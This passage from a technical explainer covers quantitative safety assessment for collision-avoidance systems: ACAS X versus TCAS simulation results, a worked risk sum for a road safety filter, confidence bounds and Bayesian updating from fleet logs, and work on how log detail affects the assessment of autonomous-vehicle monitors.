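ACAS X did better in all three sets of encounters, but the near-miss probability varied by a factor of about 100 between them. The improvement ranged from 17 to 54 percent, so even a ratio depends on which encounters the engineers choose.

A newer system with a good ratio can also fail in encounters that the older one would have handled. Lee and colleagues ran two simulators side by side to look for encounters in which only one of the systems failed. From 2,700 starting situations, they found 28 flight paths with a near miss under ACAS X but not under TCAS, and 39 with the reverse. ACAS X, the newer system, tends to alert later, which reduces unnecessary alarms but can leave too little time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast.

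Intruders that manoeuvre unexpectedly also cause failures in the air. In some of the failures, two aircraft were flying level at different heights when one suddenly accelerated up or down towards the other just before they passed. The simulated pilots took five seconds to respond to the first instruction, which was too long for any instruction to help. Designers could make the system alert pilots earlier, but it would then also alert them in many harmless encounters. Lee and colleagues think such manoeuvres are even rarer in reality than in their model, partly because the real system warns pilots about nearby traffic beforehand, which the simulation left out.

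The same approach could work for a safety filter on the road. Engineers would run the same set of violations, such as hard stops and red-light running, with the filter on and off. If 10 percent ended in a collision without the filter and 2 percent with it, the risk ratio would be 0.2. Road traffic involves more kinds of road user and conflict than an encounter model for aircraft has to cover, so the ratio would depend even more on which violations the engineers chose.

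### Adding the three terms

An estimate for a whole system combines figures from all these methods in the sum that bounds P(F). The following inputs are invented, and each one is for an hour of driving:

- The probability of a failure under the behaviour assumption is 10⁻⁷.
- The probability of a filter fault is 10⁻⁷.
- The probability that another driver breaks the assumption is 10⁻⁴, and 2 percent of violations lead to harm.

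The last term is 10⁻⁴ × 0.02 = 2 × 10⁻⁶, so the total is

**10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁷ + 2 × 10⁻⁶ = 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour**

or about one failure in 455,000 hours. Broken assumptions account for 91 percent of it.

| Change to the inputs | Total per hour | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ | – |
| Failures under the assumption ten times rarer | 2.11 × 10⁻⁶ | 4% |
| No failures under the assumption and no filter faults | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 9% |
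| Harm in 1 percent of violations instead of 2 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 45% |

With these inputs, a team that spent years making its proof ten times stronger would reduce the total by about 4 percent. Larger following distances or better emergency braking could reduce it far more. But if filter faults were a hundred times more common, at 10⁻⁵ per hour, they would be the largest contributor, and the team should improve the sensors first.

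### Carrying the uncertainty through

The total of 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ is only a best estimate, because each input is uncertain. To get an upper limit with 95 percent confidence, engineers can divide the permitted 5 percent chance of error among the four inputs. If each input's upper limit has at most a 1.25 percent chance of being wrong, all four limits hold with at least 95 percent confidence. This is true even if the errors are related, because the chance that at least one limit is wrong can't exceed the sum of the four individual chances.

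Suppose, again with invented data, that the engineers have

- 50 violations in 500,000 hours of logged driving, which gives an upper limit of 1.37 × 10⁻⁴ per hour at 98.75 percent confidence
- 100 harmful outcomes in 5,000 simulated violations, which gives an upper limit of 2.5 percent
- upper limits of 2 × 10⁻⁷ each for failures under the assumption and for filter faults

The upper limit for the total is then 2 × 10⁻⁷ + 2 × 10⁻⁷ + 1.37 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.025, or about 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is 1.7 times the best estimate. Adding four separate 95 percent limits would give a lower figure but guarantee only 80 percent confidence in it.

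The engineers could split the allowed chance of error unevenly, giving more to the violation rate, which contributes most to the total, and less to the filter faults. But they must choose the split before looking at the data, since otherwise they could pick whichever one gives the lowest failure estimate.

These limits cover only sampling error. If the simulated drivers react unrealistically, the true share of harmful violations may be well above 2.5 percent, and running more simulations won't reveal the error. Engineers can at least test how much this matters by recalculating the total with a higher share. At 5 percent, its upper limit would rise from 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ to about 7.3 × 10⁻⁶.

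### Updating the figure in service

In this example, a fleet that drives a million hours a year would log about 100 violations but only two resulting failures, so a change in other drivers' behaviour would show up in the violations long before anyone could detect it in the crash record.

A simple way to update the violation rate is to treat the earlier evidence as a violations in b hours and add the new data. After y more violations in T hours, the estimate is

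**(a + y)/(b + T)**

In Bayesian terms, this is the mean of a gamma distribution. Suppose the fleet had 50 violations in its first 500,000 hours and then 12 in the next 100,000. The new rate is 62/600,000, or 1.03 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, and the total rises slightly to about 2.27 × 10⁻⁶.

If the fleet instead logged 30 violations in the next 100,000 hours, the engineers should not use the formula's result of 80/600,000, or 1.33 × 10⁻⁴. A jump this large would have less than a one in 10,000 chance of occurring if the rate were unchanged, so something has probably changed. Perhaps the cars have moved to a busier district, or a new policy is cutting in more aggressively. The engineers should set the old record aside, at least until they know the reason. The recent data alone give 3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour and a total of 6.2 × 10⁻⁶, nearly three times the original estimate.

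Engineers can also use logs to update the estimate of filter faults, if the logs are detailed enough. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either allows a proposed action or intervenes. It can fail by missing a danger or by intervening unnecessarily. Missed dangers are fairly easy to identify from what happened next. Unnecessary interventions are harder to identify, because if the car brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or been pointless. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, usually in simulation, so the doubts about simulated drivers apply here too.

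Salako and Muhammad also show that a vague log can make a monitor look better than it should. They apply conservative Bayesian inference to a monitor that makes one error after a long clean record. If the log records only that an error occurred, a finite number of further correct decisions restores the assessor's confidence. If it also records the kind of error, the same assessor's confidence can fall to zero and never recover, because the assessor's stated beliefs allowed that a good monitor might never make that kind of error. The assessor can avoid this by justifying a minimum rate for each kind of error, but not by recording less. Engineers should therefore log each decision with its inputs and the software version, and record missed dangers separately from false alarms.
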